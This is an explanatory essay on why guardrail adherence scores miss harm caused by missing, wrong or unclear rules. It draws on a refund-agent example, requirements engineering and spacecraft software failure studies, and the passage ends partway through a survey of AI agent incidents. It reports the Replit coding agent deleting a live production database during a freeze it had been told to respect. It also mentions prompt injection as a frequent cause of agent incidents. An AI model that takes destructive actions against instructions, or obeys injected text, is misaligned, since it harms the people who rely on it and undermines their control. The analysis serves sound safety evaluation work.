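# Perfect compliance with incomplete rules and the limits of guardrail adherence metrics

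## How an agent can keep every rule and still cause harm

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as looking up records, running code, sending messages or moving money. Organisations that deploy agents give them rules, which many vendors and researchers call guardrails. A rule is either a line in the agent's instructions or a check in the surrounding software that blocks a forbidden action. A guardrail adherence score is the share of tasks or actions in which an agent broke none of the rules that the evaluators tested.

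A guardrail adherence score counts broken rules. An agent can cause harm without breaking any if the rule that would have prevented the harm is missing, wrong or unclear. This is called compliant harm, and it doesn't lower the score. The amount of compliant harm possible under a perfect score depends on coverage, the share of hazardous situations for which a correct and clear rule exists.

### A refund agent with four rules

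Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles returns. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and change delivery addresses. The shop has given it four rules:

1. Refund an order if the customer has returned the item and the shop delivered it within the last 30 days.
2. Refuse if the shop delivered it earlier than that.
3. Pass any refund above £200 to a human supervisor.
4. Never reveal another customer's data.

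A customer returns a £150 coat and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, sees that the return is logged and that the coat was delivered 12 days ago, and pays the refund. Two days later the money still hasn't appeared in the customer's bank account, so the customer writes again. The agent looks up the same order, sees the same return and a delivery date still recent enough for a refund, and pays another £150.

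The shop is £150 short, and the agent has kept all four rules both times. The two payments total £300, but the supervisor rule applies to each refund separately, and neither exceeds £200. The order record may well list the earlier payment, but no rule requires the agent to look for it. An evaluator who scored the two actions against the four rules would report 100% adherence.

### Requirement, specification and rule

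Software engineers have terms for the gap between the instructions a system follows and the result its owners need. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, sets them out. Zave later summed up the paper's position by writing that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the paper, classifies statements by grammatical mood. Indicative statements describe the world as it is with or without the machine, and those relevant to a project make up its domain knowledge. Optative statements describe the world as somebody would like the machine to make it. A requirement is an optative statement of what the customer wants. A specification is also optative, but engineers can implement it directly, and it exists to support the requirement.

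Zave and Jackson's test of whether the work is complete fits on one line:

K, S ⊢ R

K is the domain knowledge, S the specification and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left together guarantee the one on its right.

In the shop, R is the unwritten requirement that the customer gets back the price of each returned item once. S is the written description of how the agent must behave, including the four rules. For S to guarantee R, K must also include the fact that either customers ask for each refund only once or the payment system rejects repeats. Neither was true. The shop can fix this by adding a rule to S ("before paying, check for an earlier refund on the order") or by changing the payment system to reject repeat refunds. The second fix works even if the agent misreads its instructions.

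Domain knowledge is easy to get wrong because a machine observes so little of the world directly. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a building that only authorised people may enter. A computer cannot observe authority, so the specification tells it to unlock the door when someone enters a valid password. This meets the requirement only on the assumption that password holders remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may hold in an office. In a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the program still satisfies its specification, but the security fails. The refund agent likewise cannot observe the coat, only a line in an order system, where "the customer has returned the item" means in practice that someone or something has set a field to "returned".

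Easterbrook breaks the question of whether a system serves its purpose into four checks:

- Does the program satisfy its specification?
- Does the specification satisfy the stated requirements, provided the stated domain properties hold?
- Did the analysts discover all the relevant requirements?
- Did they discover all the relevant domain properties?

An adherence score measures only whether the program satisfies the parts of its specification that the evaluators turned into tests. The shop could raise its agent's score from 95% to 100% and learn nothing about the other three checks.

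### Reliability and safety

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2012), an accident researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause losses. She concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

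One of Leveson's cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized and killed 193 passengers and crew. Ships usually have watertight compartments below the waterline, but the *Herald* had an open car deck instead, so that vehicles could drive on and off easily. When water reached that deck, it ran to one side as the ferry turned. Different people had decided on the vessel's design, the harbour's design, the cargo, the passengers and the traffic schedule. Each decided reliably on the information they had, but none knew how their decisions affected the others. She concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that checking the parts one at a time cannot establish it.

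The refund agent shows that reliability isn't sufficient to prevent harm, and a small change to the example shows that it isn't necessary either. An agent might send a third of its £150 refunds to the supervisor for no good reason. It would depart from its specification every day and annoy the supervisor, but it would pay no refunds wrongly. Its adherence score would be far worse than that of the agent that paid twice.

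*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the argument to AI using Leveson's concept of a hazard, a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with unfavourable conditions around the system. In the shop, the hazard is an order that the agent has already refunded and would still refund again. The shop loses money if the customer sends a second message, which is outside the agent's control. Dobbe's own example is predictive policing. Even if engineers adjust a crime-prediction model until it passes a fairness metric, officers who use their discretion in a biased way will still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already over-police.

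If K were true and S complete, K, S ⊢ R would hold, and an agent that kept every rule could not cause any loss that R excludes. Reliability and safety would then coincide. Anyone who infers safety from adherence therefore assumes that the rules are complete. Easterbrook considers that a poor assumption for any specification, since analysts usually miss some requirements. Leveson reports in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004) that in most software-related accidents known to her, the components had operated according to their specifications.

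### Sorting a failure by its origin

To find out what went wrong in a particular case, an investigator starts from the action or failure to act that led most directly to the harm and collects the rules in force at that moment. The investigator then asks these questions in order and stops at the first one that produces a label.

1. **Did the action break a rule that clearly applied to it?** Then it is a violation. The refund agent commits one if it pays for an item that the shop delivered 45 days ago.
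2. **Did the agent select an allowed action and carry out a different one?** Then it is a slip. A customer asks for delivery to 14 Mill Lane and the agent enters 41.
3. **Did any rule cover the situation?** If none did, the failure is a missing rule.
4. **Did that rule have a settled meaning in the situation?** If its terms are undefined there, or it conflicts with another rule, it is an unclear rule. An order arrives in two parcels, one 33 days ago and one 28 days ago, and the customer returns everything. The 30-day rule gives no date to count from.
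5. **Did the agent follow a clear rule into harm?** This is all that remains, and it is a wrong rule. The shop recalls a heater as a fire risk, and the agent refuses refunds to people who received theirs two months ago, exactly as the rule on older deliveries demands.

The question about violations comes first because an adherence score also counts every broken rule, whatever the cause. The question about slips has to come before the one about missing rules because no sensible rule set contains "do not enter the wrong house number", so every typing error would otherwise count as a missing rule. Unclear rules come before wrong ones because nobody can tell whether an agent caused harm by following a rule until the rule's meaning is settled.

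### Catch-all rules

Suppose the shop adds a fifth rule: do no harm. The second refund, which harmed the shop, becomes a violation, and so does refusing the owner of the dangerous heater. Every harm now counts as a violation, so the procedure always stops at its first question and can never identify a missing, wrong or unclear rule. The adherence score also changes meaning, because the evaluator has to decide whether harm occurred before deciding whether the agent complied.

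The remedy is to count only rules specific enough that two readers would have agreed beforehand on what they forbid. An evaluator can test this by giving two people the rule and a batch of situations, each with a proposed action but not its outcome, and asking them separately whether the rule allows the action. Under "do no harm", they may well agree on the easy cases, but that is no reason to count the rule, because everyone would have settled those cases the same way without it. They are likely to disagree about a customer who is short of money and asks for a refund on day 31, since refusing harms the customer and paying harms the shop.

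Readers who judge whether an agent broke a rule must work independently. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two people independently screened 50 reported incidents for inclusion in a study, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports no agreement figure because the second person, who checked all 487 records, could see the existing labels. Neither team was judging whether an agent had broken a rule, but the same precaution applies to that question, perhaps more strongly, because a reader who knows that someone has already called an action a violation will find it easier to see one.

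A catch-all rule can stay in the agent's instructions even if it is left out of the count. It may make the agent more careful, but it is not evidence that the rules covered a situation.

### Hindsight

After an accident, anyone can write the rule that would have prevented it. "Never refund an order twice" looks obvious once the £150 has gone. If we blamed a missing rule whenever someone could write one afterwards, nearly every accident would count, and we couldn't use the label to judge how well the rule-writers had done their work.

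Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, examined 47 incidents in which software, mostly in spacecraft and aircraft, behaved unexpectedly. She asked whether additional code could have averted the incident and, separately, "Could/should it have been reasonably known?", within the means of the project. She judged that 20% of the incidents arose because people lacked knowledge they could not have gained beforehand with reasonable effort. She calls this category highly subjective and concedes that with unlimited testing people could arguably have known everything.

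Two of her incidents from 1965 show the difference. Engineers had measured the Gemini 3 capsule's lift in wind-tunnel tests, but the tests overestimated it, and the capsule landed 84 kilometres short. Gemini 5 landed 130 kilometres short because a programmer had entered the Earth's rotation as 360 degrees per 24 hours instead of 360.98, although the correct figure was available to anyone who checked.

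For an agent, the corresponding question is what the people who wrote the rules knew, or could have learned with reasonable effort, before the harm. Evidence includes earlier complaints, test results, requirements in other documents and common knowledge of the trade. If there is no such evidence, the missing rule should still count as a gap in any estimate of coverage, with a note that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, so that nobody treats it as proof of careless rule-writing.

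Hindsight can also make an action look like a violation when it wasn't one. In 1994, a US Army helicopter was shot down by friendly fire over northern Iraq. The official report listed the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the required radio frequency in its chain of events. An independent account, cited by Leveson in *Engineering a Safer World*, adds that the American commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from this requirement to reduce a different danger. The pilots were following orders. An investigator who stopped at the radio frequency would record a violation and miss the conflict between the two instructions.

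Apparent slips also need careful investigation. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, typed R into the flight computer instead of ROZO, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The approach chart identified the ROZO beacon by the letter R, which makes the error harder to dismiss as a plain slip. Leveson lists seven explanations for the wrong entry, from pilot error to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and holds that an investigator needs all of them. Dobbe describes the habit of focusing on what the operator did wrong, instead of what made sense in the circumstances, as hindsight bias. Before classifying an action as a violation or a slip, it helps to ask whether anyone had overridden the rule and whether the information available to the agent made the action reasonable.

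### The double refund

Both payments satisfy the four rules as two independent readers would understand them, so there is no violation. The agent selected a refund and issued a refund, so there is no slip either, though ruling out a slip depends on the log. If the agent had selected a single refund and resent the request after the payment tool timed out, the shop would have lost the same £150 through a slip.

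The 30-day rule is better read as not covering the second request. It settles which orders qualify, but an instruction to refund an order is complete after one refund. The rule leaves open what to do when the customer asks again, so the failure is a missing rule. One could argue instead that the rule did cover the request, since the customer had returned the coat and the delivery was recent, and that the agent caused harm by following a clear but wrong rule. An evaluator who prefers that label will make the same repair and report the same adherence score. The shop could easily have anticipated a repeated request, because customers who write twice about the same payment are nothing new in retail.

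### The Replit deletion

Replit's coding agent builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 it deleted a company founder's live production database during a declared freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. Kumar and colleagues treat the deletion as a case of real data loss and note that it reportedly came despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's later statement that it had deleted the database "without permission".

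This is a violation because the agent deleted the database despite the freeze. Two readers who knew about the freeze and saw the proposed command would both have called it forbidden. An adherence test that included the freeze would have recorded the failure, so the score measures the right thing here, unlike in the double refund case. The agent's confession adds little, because a language model generates such a statement after the event and it is weak evidence of what produced the action.

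During the freeze, the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the freeze was a line in S, and no fact in K prevented the deletion if the agent ignored that line. A permission setting could have supplied such a fact, just as a payment system could by rejecting a second refund.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander as it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, names premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. The board could not rule out other failures but had little doubt about this one.

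According to the board's reconstruction, the lander unfolded its three legs at about 1,500 metres. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the lander would not tip over. Unfolding the legs also disturbed the sensors, causing false signals that lasted, on average, between 5 and 33 milliseconds in tests. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two consecutive positive readings as a touchdown, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to register. The software then stored the result. At 40 metres the radar triggered the shutdown logic, and the software checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. By then the false signals had passed and the sensors looked healthy, but the touchdown was still stored, so the software shut the engines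 down. The lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second.

The mission's engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals, so the system-level requirements said that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height they later changed to 40 meters. JPL's board explains that this clause was meant to protect against failed sensors and brief false signals but mentioned neither. When the engineers transferred the system requirements to the software requirements specification, which governed the programming and its tests, they left out this clause but kept everything else on touchdown sensing.

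The software met every remaining requirement. The specification required it to check the sensors throughout the descent, to mark a sensor as bad if it indicated touchdown on two consecutive reads when the shutdown logic came on, and to declare a landing after two consecutive positive reads from any one good sensor. The unit tests checked the software against its stated requirements, so they did not test for the fault.

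Accounts of the accident differ on whether the software broke a rule. Prokop writes that the software was meant to discount early touchdown signals and that the programmers did not implement this correctly, which suggests a violation. Leveson writes that the software requirements did not describe the false signals, so the designers did not account for them, which suggests a missing rule. The accounts differ because they judge the software against different documents. The software did not violate its own specification, but it at least arguably violated the system-level requirements, since a reading from 1,500 metres affected a decision at 40 metres, although one could dispute whether storing a reading amounts to using it.

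A component should be judged only by the rules that reached it. By that standard, the lander's software failed because a rule was missing. For an AI agent, the rules that count are the instructions it received and the checks enforced on it. A policy manual does not count, however clear it is, even if an employee used it to write those instructions.

The lander's failure was also clearly foreseeable without hindsight. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals, but the programmers did not take them into account when they reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. In June 1998 a test of leg deployment with the touchdown software running missed the problem because of a wiring error, and nobody repeated the test after technicians corrected the wiring. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed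 a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but the contractor's description of the software design and testing satisfied them.

A test of the next lander revealed the fault when an engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down anyway. The fix was one line of code that resets the stored signal.

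## What studies of spacecraft and industrial control software found

One missing clause probably caused the loss of Mars Polar Lander, but a single accident can't show how common such failures are. Estimating that requires a large collection of failures sorted by cause. Researchers have assembled several for spacecraft and industrial control systems since the early 1990s, and the share of failures they attribute to requirements ranges from under 10% to nearly all. Much of that range comes from differences in what they chose to count.

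The studies concern conventional software, which does whatever its programmers wrote and cannot disregard an instruction as an AI agent can, so nothing in the data exactly matches a violation. The closest equivalent is a coding fault, where the program departs from a clear written requirement. Tests against the written requirements can catch coding faults, just as adherence tests can catch broken rules. Such tests do not catch requirements flaws, which correspond to missing, wrong or unclear rules. The ratio of coding faults to requirements flaws gives a rough idea of how much harm would remain if software followed its instructions perfectly.

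### Errors that testers caught before launch

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, studied software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo space probes. She asked "why?" three times about each error with "potentially significant or catastrophic effects", of which there were 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. The first answer was the fault in the program. The second was the human error that caused the fault, such as misunderstanding an interface specification. The third was a flaw in the development process that made the human error likely, such as poor communication between systems engineers and programmers.

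About half of the program faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were behavioural, meaning the software had the required function but performed it contrary to the functional requirements. In the other cases, the software omitted a necessary operation (often a check that incoming data were reasonable), contained a wrong value in a condition or limit, or interacted wrongly with another component. Wrong conditions and limits were particularly dangerous, since 73% of them were safety-related.

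Lutz then looked for the causes behind these faults. Behavioural faults, omitted operations and wrong limits came mainly from people failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. Without this second step, the results would have suggested that programmers had mostly failed to follow their instructions.

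Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements, which were only some of the 209 errors. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to accompany functional faults that affected safety as those that did not. Errors without safety consequences more often originated in the design phase.

A decade later, Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, examined 326 anomaly reports that testers had filed on the software of NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers. Staff write an anomaly report whenever a system surprises them, even if it later turns out to have behaved correctly. For each report, Lutz and Mikulski recorded what staff were doing when the anomaly appeared, what triggered it, what staff fixed in response and the type of fix. Each researcher classified every report,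 and they settled disagreements by discussion.

Of the 326 reports, 65 (20%) involved what the researchers call requirements discovery, in which the team learned something new about the requirements. In 35 of the 65, engineers added a new or missing requirement to the software. One required a component to wait until a motor had finished its initial move. In three more, engineers left the software unchanged and wrote a new operating procedure. In total, 38 reports (12%) involved a missing requirement.

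The remaining 27 came from testers misunderstanding written requirements that the software already met. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but the commands ran when the component restarted, as required. Such misunderstandings are a useful warning, because an operator might make the same mistake in flight.

### Anomalies in flight

Lutz and Mikulski applied the same method to 189 reports from seven spacecraft that had already launched, including Galileo, Cassini and Mars Polar Lander. They used only reports in the highest class of criticality, which for uncrewed spacecraft means a serious risk to the mission rather than to people.

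Requirements discovery accounted for 25 of the 189 reports (13%). New or missing requirements made up 18 of these, or just under 10% of the total. In one case, which resembles the double refund, a spacecraft performed an orbit-lowering manoeuvre twice instead of once after software went into an active area of memory too soon. The operators wrote a procedure to prevent a repeat.

These low percentages partly reflect the denominator. In a companion paper on the same 189 reports, Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, note that only 44 led engineers to change the software on board. In the other 145, people changed something else, such as procedures, documentation or software on the ground. Of the 44 software cases:

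- 15 needed a change to the code alone, such as adjusting a timeout.
- 11 needed a new requirement.
- 9 needed a change to the design logic.
- 9 were of other kinds, including faulty patches and five that the researchers could not yet classify.

New requirements therefore account for 25% of the cases in which engineers changed flight software. Code-only changes were more common, at 34%, even in this study, which people might cite to show the importance of requirements.

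Seven of the 11 new requirements dealt with rare events. In one case, an unexpected outflow of debris interfered with a spacecraft's ability to determine its position. The other four requirements compensated for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned. It is debatable whether a requirement to cope with a broken panel was missing at launch or became necessary only when the panel broke. Without the four hardware cases, the share falls from 25% to 16%.

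None of the 11 corrected an existing requirement, which Lutz and Mikulski had not expected. This matters for sorting failures because the requirements in these cases were incomplete, but the existing ones were correct. Lutz and Mikulski say the missing requirements were hard to find because they concerned "subtle, rare, or unexpected circumstances or scenarios". They doubt that developers could easily change their requirements process to prevent such late additions, but they recommend more thorough analysis of hazards and faults.

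They also checked whether operators had been hiding flaws in flight software by working around them on the ground. Only six of the 145 other reports involved a problem with the flight software. Anticipating the scenarios in those six reports during development would not have changed the software's requirements.

### Accidents and serious incidents

In an anomaly count, a failure that ends a mission has the same weight as a noisy sensor. Researchers can instead learn about severe failures by working backwards from accidents and near misses.

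In *Out of control* (2003), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorted 34 industrial incidents involving control systems by the phase in which the main cause arose. That phase was specification in 44% of incidents, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%.

Those percentages represent 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 of only 34 incidents, so reclassifying one case changes a share by about three percentage points. The analysis is unchanged from the first edition of 1995, but HSE considers the findings still valid. HSE chose the case studies to raise awareness of preventable defects, so they aren't a random sample of failures. They also aren't all software failures, because a control system includes sensors, wiring and switches as well.

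The 44% covers wrong or unclear specifications as well as missing requirements. Specification problems may also have contributed to incidents in the other groups. For example, somebody who modifies a working system may not know which requirements the original design protected, and HSE would count the resulting incident under changes after commissioning.

Prokop studied 47 software incidents and considered a fifth of them unforeseeable. She judged that engineers could have averted 17 of the 47 (36%) by adding code. The figure is 30% in her abstract but 36% in her results table and conclusions.

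Prokop later enlarged the collection. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents, of which 22 (40%) involved missing code and nine (16%) were not reasonably foreseeable. Her published judgements on each incident show that all nine unforeseeable incidents are among the 22 with missing code. In the other 13 (24% of all incidents), people could reasonably have known that they needed the missing code. The 24% figure is a fairer basis than the 40% for judging the work of rule-writers.

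Prokop classed only 10 of the 55 incidents (18%) as ordinary programming errors, such as mistyped code or faulty timing between concurrent processes. One incident, a 2020 outage at Amazon Web Services, counts as both a programming error and missing code. The other 24 incidents (44%) involved neither. In six of these, an operator or procedure gave the system a bad command, and in another six the stored data were wrong. Mars Climate Orbiter, for instance, was lost because two software systems used different units. In most of the rest, the logic was faulty in some other way.

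Missing code is also not quite the same as a missing requirement. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the 180th meridian. Someone could have written a requirement that calculations account for the date line, but Prokop thinks requirements documents are in practice far less detailed than that, and she asks whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the fault. Code can also faithfully carry out a wrong requirement, which her question about adding code would not detect. Her 40% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of requirements flaws.

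Her judgements on individual incidents are open to challenge. She classes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software responded to faulty sensor input and 346 people died, as something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Arguably, designers of a safety-critical system should always ask what happens if a sensor fails. Reclassifying that one entry would raise the foreseeable share of missing code from 24% to 25%. The collection also includes only incidents for which her teams found credible documentation, so it probably overrepresents famous failures.

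### The evidence that coding faults dominate

The strongest contrary figures come from *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes*, in which Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill analysed a much larger sample of 2,500 change requests from one large, safety-critical NASA mission. The requests had accumulated over 10 years, and the software had millions of lines of code in 21 components. The mission's independent verification team gave the researchers domain knowledge and feedback on the quality of the data.

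Coding faults, requirements faults and data problems were the three main types and together caused 82% to 86% of the problems in each release. Fewer than 9% of the requests concerned safety-critical failures, and coding faults caused almost half of those. Only 3% of the requests, about 75, arose from problems that appeared in orbit, and coding faults caused 53% of these.

On these figures, a programmer who made no mistakes would prevent about half of the most serious failures. This is evidence against the claim that conformance to written requirements hardly matters for safety. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill regard the pattern as typical. They cite three other studies, including later work by Lutz and Mikulski, in which coding, interface and integration faults together nearly equalled or outnumbered requirements and design faults.

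Their sample, however, includes only requests that people filed because the software did not conform, or might not conform, to a requirement. They define a failure in the same way, as a departure from required behaviour. If software met every documented requirement and still caused trouble, as in an equivalent of the double refund, nobody could report a non-conformance, and the sample would omit the event however much money it cost.

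Some requirements flaws still pass the filter. Large projects write requirements in layers, and the specification for one component can fail to conform to the requirements for the whole system. A clause that goes missing between the two layers, as on Mars Polar Lander, could appear in the sample as a requirements fault. The sample leaves out any need that no document mentioned at any level. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the researchers could see mismatches between the program and S, and between parts of S, but not the parts of R that nobody had written down.

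Nobody knows how many events the filter excluded, but we can calculate how many it would take to change the conclusion. Suppose coding faults caused 50 of 100 recorded safety-critical failures. The coding share would fall to a quarter if the filter had excluded 100 more failures in which the software met every written requirement, and to a tenth if it had excluded 400.

Lutz and Mikulski's 44 software cases offer a rough check on the filter's effect, because operators could report an anomaly whenever the software surprised them, even if it violated no written requirement. Code-only changes make up 15 of the 44 cases, or 34%. Removing the 11 cases that led to new requirements, which a non-conformance filter might have excluded, raises that share to 45%, much closer to Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's 53%. The comparison is loose because the missions differ, the numbers are small, and a change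 to the code does not prove that a programmer made a mistake. Still, it suggests that the filter accounts for part of the high coding share, perhaps around 10 percentage points. Even with an effect that large, coding faults would remain a major cause of serious failures.

### Leveson's claim about software accidents

Leveson has long argued that nearly all serious accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements, not coding errors. A plausible explanation is that testers compare software with its written requirements, so they tend to find coding faults and miss absent requirements. By the time a system is in use, most coding faults should be gone, but the requirements flaws should remain.

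If so, requirements flaws should make up a larger share of all flaws once a system is in operation. In Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's data their share fell, while the shares of coding, design and integration faults rose. The filter could explain some of this, since it hides the flaws that the mechanism predicts. It can't explain why Lutz and Mikulski also found a smaller share in flight, with new or missing requirements in 12% of test anomalies and just under 10% of critical anomalies after launch. They suggest that testing removes requirements defects well. But their test and flight data come from different spacecraft, and only the flight reports were restricted to critical anomalies, so the small fall is weak evidence either way.

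A study of a product that had been on the market for a few months fits Leveson's view better. Lauesen and Vinter, whom Lutz and Mikulski cite, examined 200 of the product's 800 defect reports. About half involved requirements defects, which is still far from nearly all, and missing requirements were the most frequent cause.

Leveson's claim is about accidents, so accidents are a fairer test of it than defects. Prokop classed 18% of her 55 incidents as programming errors, so flawed requirements could account for at most 82%. Six of the remaining incidents began with a bad command, and excluding them lowers the maximum to 71%.

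A defender of the claim could answer that the software should have refused the bad commands, so the missing requirement was a check on the operator. Such checks are often a good idea, but this answer relies on hindsight. If a requirement can count as missing even when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the need for it, the claim becomes true by definition.

The evidence for the claim also has a gap. Leveson herself reports that several of the spacecraft accident investigations she studied implicated the software but never examined its development. Anyone who traces such an accident to its requirements has to infer part of the explanation, because the same faulty line of code can come from a coding error or a misunderstood requirement, depending on what the programmer knew.

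A weaker version of the claim has better support. An article published by NASA (2013) describes a review of 130 root causes of spacecraft software problems. Most came from "inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface" rather than coding errors. In HSE's analysis, design and implementation together account for only 15% of incidents. Along with Prokop's 18%, these results suggest that simple programming mistakes cause a minority of serious failures. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's figures are the main reason for doubt, because they put that minority close to half.

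These studies don't show that flawed requirements cause nearly all the remaining failures. The NASA review combines requirements with design, and it counts cases where people misunderstood a requirement along with cases where they never had one. Prokop's remaining incidents include wrong data and bad commands.

### Why the shares differ so much

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows how the same accident can fit more than one category. Its engineers had reused a navigation routine from Ariane 4. The new rocket flew with a greater horizontal velocity, and the routine failed while converting a number too large for the space available. Both navigation units ran the same software, so both failed. Ariane 5 did not need the routine, which was still running 40 seconds after launch only because Ariane 4 had needed it.

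Prokop classes this as a programming error that involved no missing code, because the conversion lacked protection against overflow. An investigator using Lutz's method would go on to ask why the protection was absent, and might find that people had failed to recognise that a requirement written for Ariane 4 no longer suited the new rocket. In Zave and Jackson's terms, K (the domain knowledge) had changed but S (the specification) had not. Under Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's rules, the case might not count at all if the routine still met every requirement written for it. The coding fault and the outdated assumption are both real, and the label depends on how far back the investigator goes.

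How far back researchers trace a fault matters most when they compare its immediate cause with its root cause. In Lutz's sample, about half of the immediate faults were behaviour contrary to the requirements, but these occurred mainly because people had not recognised or understood those requirements. A table of immediate faults would make the programmers look responsible, while a table of human errors would point to the requirements.

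Some researchers count repairs instead of causes, which can mislead in either direction. In Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's sample, engineers changed requirements in 53% of cases and code in 47%, including 14% in which they changed both. Yet coding faults caused almost half of the safety-critical failures and most of those in orbit. Repairs are a poor guide to causes on spacecraft because, as the NASA article explains, software is usually the only thing engineers can change after launch. They rewrite it to make up for broken hardware, as they did in four of Lutz and Mikulski's 11 cases.

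Including misunderstood requirements also raises the share considerably, from 12% to 20% in Lutz and Mikulski's test data. For someone assessing an AI agent's rules, the lower figure is closer to the share of missing rules. But a misunderstanding can also be a sign that a rule is unclear. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover and "stow" meant opening it. The software met its requirements, but anyone who read the commands in their ordinary sense would have moved the cover the wrong way.

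The results also depend on whether the sample consists of accidents or defects, and whether people found them before or after release. Defect samples are larger and more systematic, but they consist mostly of minor problems. Collections of accidents concentrate on serious harm, but they are small and depend on which failures somebody documented. The effect of severity is also inconsistent across studies. Lutz found that safety-related errors originated in requirements more often than other errors did, whereas Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill found that coding faults were the most likely cause of safety-critical failures. Both studies covered NASA spacecraft software, and part of the disagreement probably comes from how they classified errors, since Lutz looked for the cause of each fault while Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill classified the fault itself.

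### The range that the evidence supports

The table sets out what each percentage measures. Shares in different rows should not be averaged, because they answer different questions.

| Study | Sample | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz | 87 Voyager and 122 Galileo safety-related errors, before launch | Behaviour contrary to functional requirements, as the immediate fault | 52% and 47% |
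| Lutz | Safety-related errors in recognising requirements, before launch | Missing requirements | Nearly half |
| HSE | 34 industrial control-system incidents | Main cause in the specification | 44% |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 326 test anomalies | New or missing requirements | 12% (20% with misunderstood ones) |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 189 critical anomalies in flight | New or missing requirements | 10% (13% with misunderstood ones) |
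| Lutz and Mikulski | 44 of those 189, in which engineers changed flight software | New requirements | 25% |
| Prokop | 47 software incidents, mostly in aerospace | Avoidable by adding code | 36% |
| Prokop | 55 software incidents, mostly in aerospace | Avoidable by adding code | 40% (24% if reasonably foreseeable) |
| Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill | Safety-critical failures among 2,500 reports of non-conformance | Coding faults | Almost 50% |
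| Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill | Failures in orbit among the same reports | Coding faults | 53% |
| Leveson | Serious accidents involving software | Requirements flaws as the underlying cause | Nearly all |

Missing requirements alone seem to account for about 10% to 40% of failures. The low end is the share among critical anomalies of every kind, including those unrelated to software. Among serious failures in which software or a control system was at fault, missing, wrong or unclear requirements probably account for between a quarter and somewhat under a half. The claim that they account for "nearly all" is defensible only if one also counts misunderstandings and every unwritten assumption.

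Coding faults caused about a fifth to a half of serious failures, depending on the study. Perfect conformance to the written requirements would have prevented these failures, but even in the study with the highest share of coding faults, about half of the serious failures would have remained.

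## What counts of agent incidents show

The spacecraft studies are only indirect evidence of how much harm would remain if AI agents kept every rule. Measuring this directly would require a collection of agents' own failures, sorted by whether the agent broke a rule. The large collections published in 2026 use other categories, which match this distinction only roughly, and their figures appear to conflict. A broken explicit rule is the recorded cause of about one in ten publicised incidents with real victims. More than one in three of the everyday failures that software developers complain about involve a broken instruction.

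### Publicised incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reports of agent incidents identify the right cause. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI models to search for reports, compare each one with the most detailed source available, and label it. The system found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The comparison led to corrections in 76 of them, and two conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

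The catalogue keeps 199 incidents in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. The most common root cause, with 82 incidents, is prompt injection, where an agent obeys instructions that somebody has placed in a web page, an email or other untrusted text. Nearly all of these are demonstrations by researchers. Only 72 of the 199 incidents caused harm in the wild, meaning outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of those had no attacker. The 72 divide as follows:

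- **Wrong target (23).** The agent acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient, account or amount.
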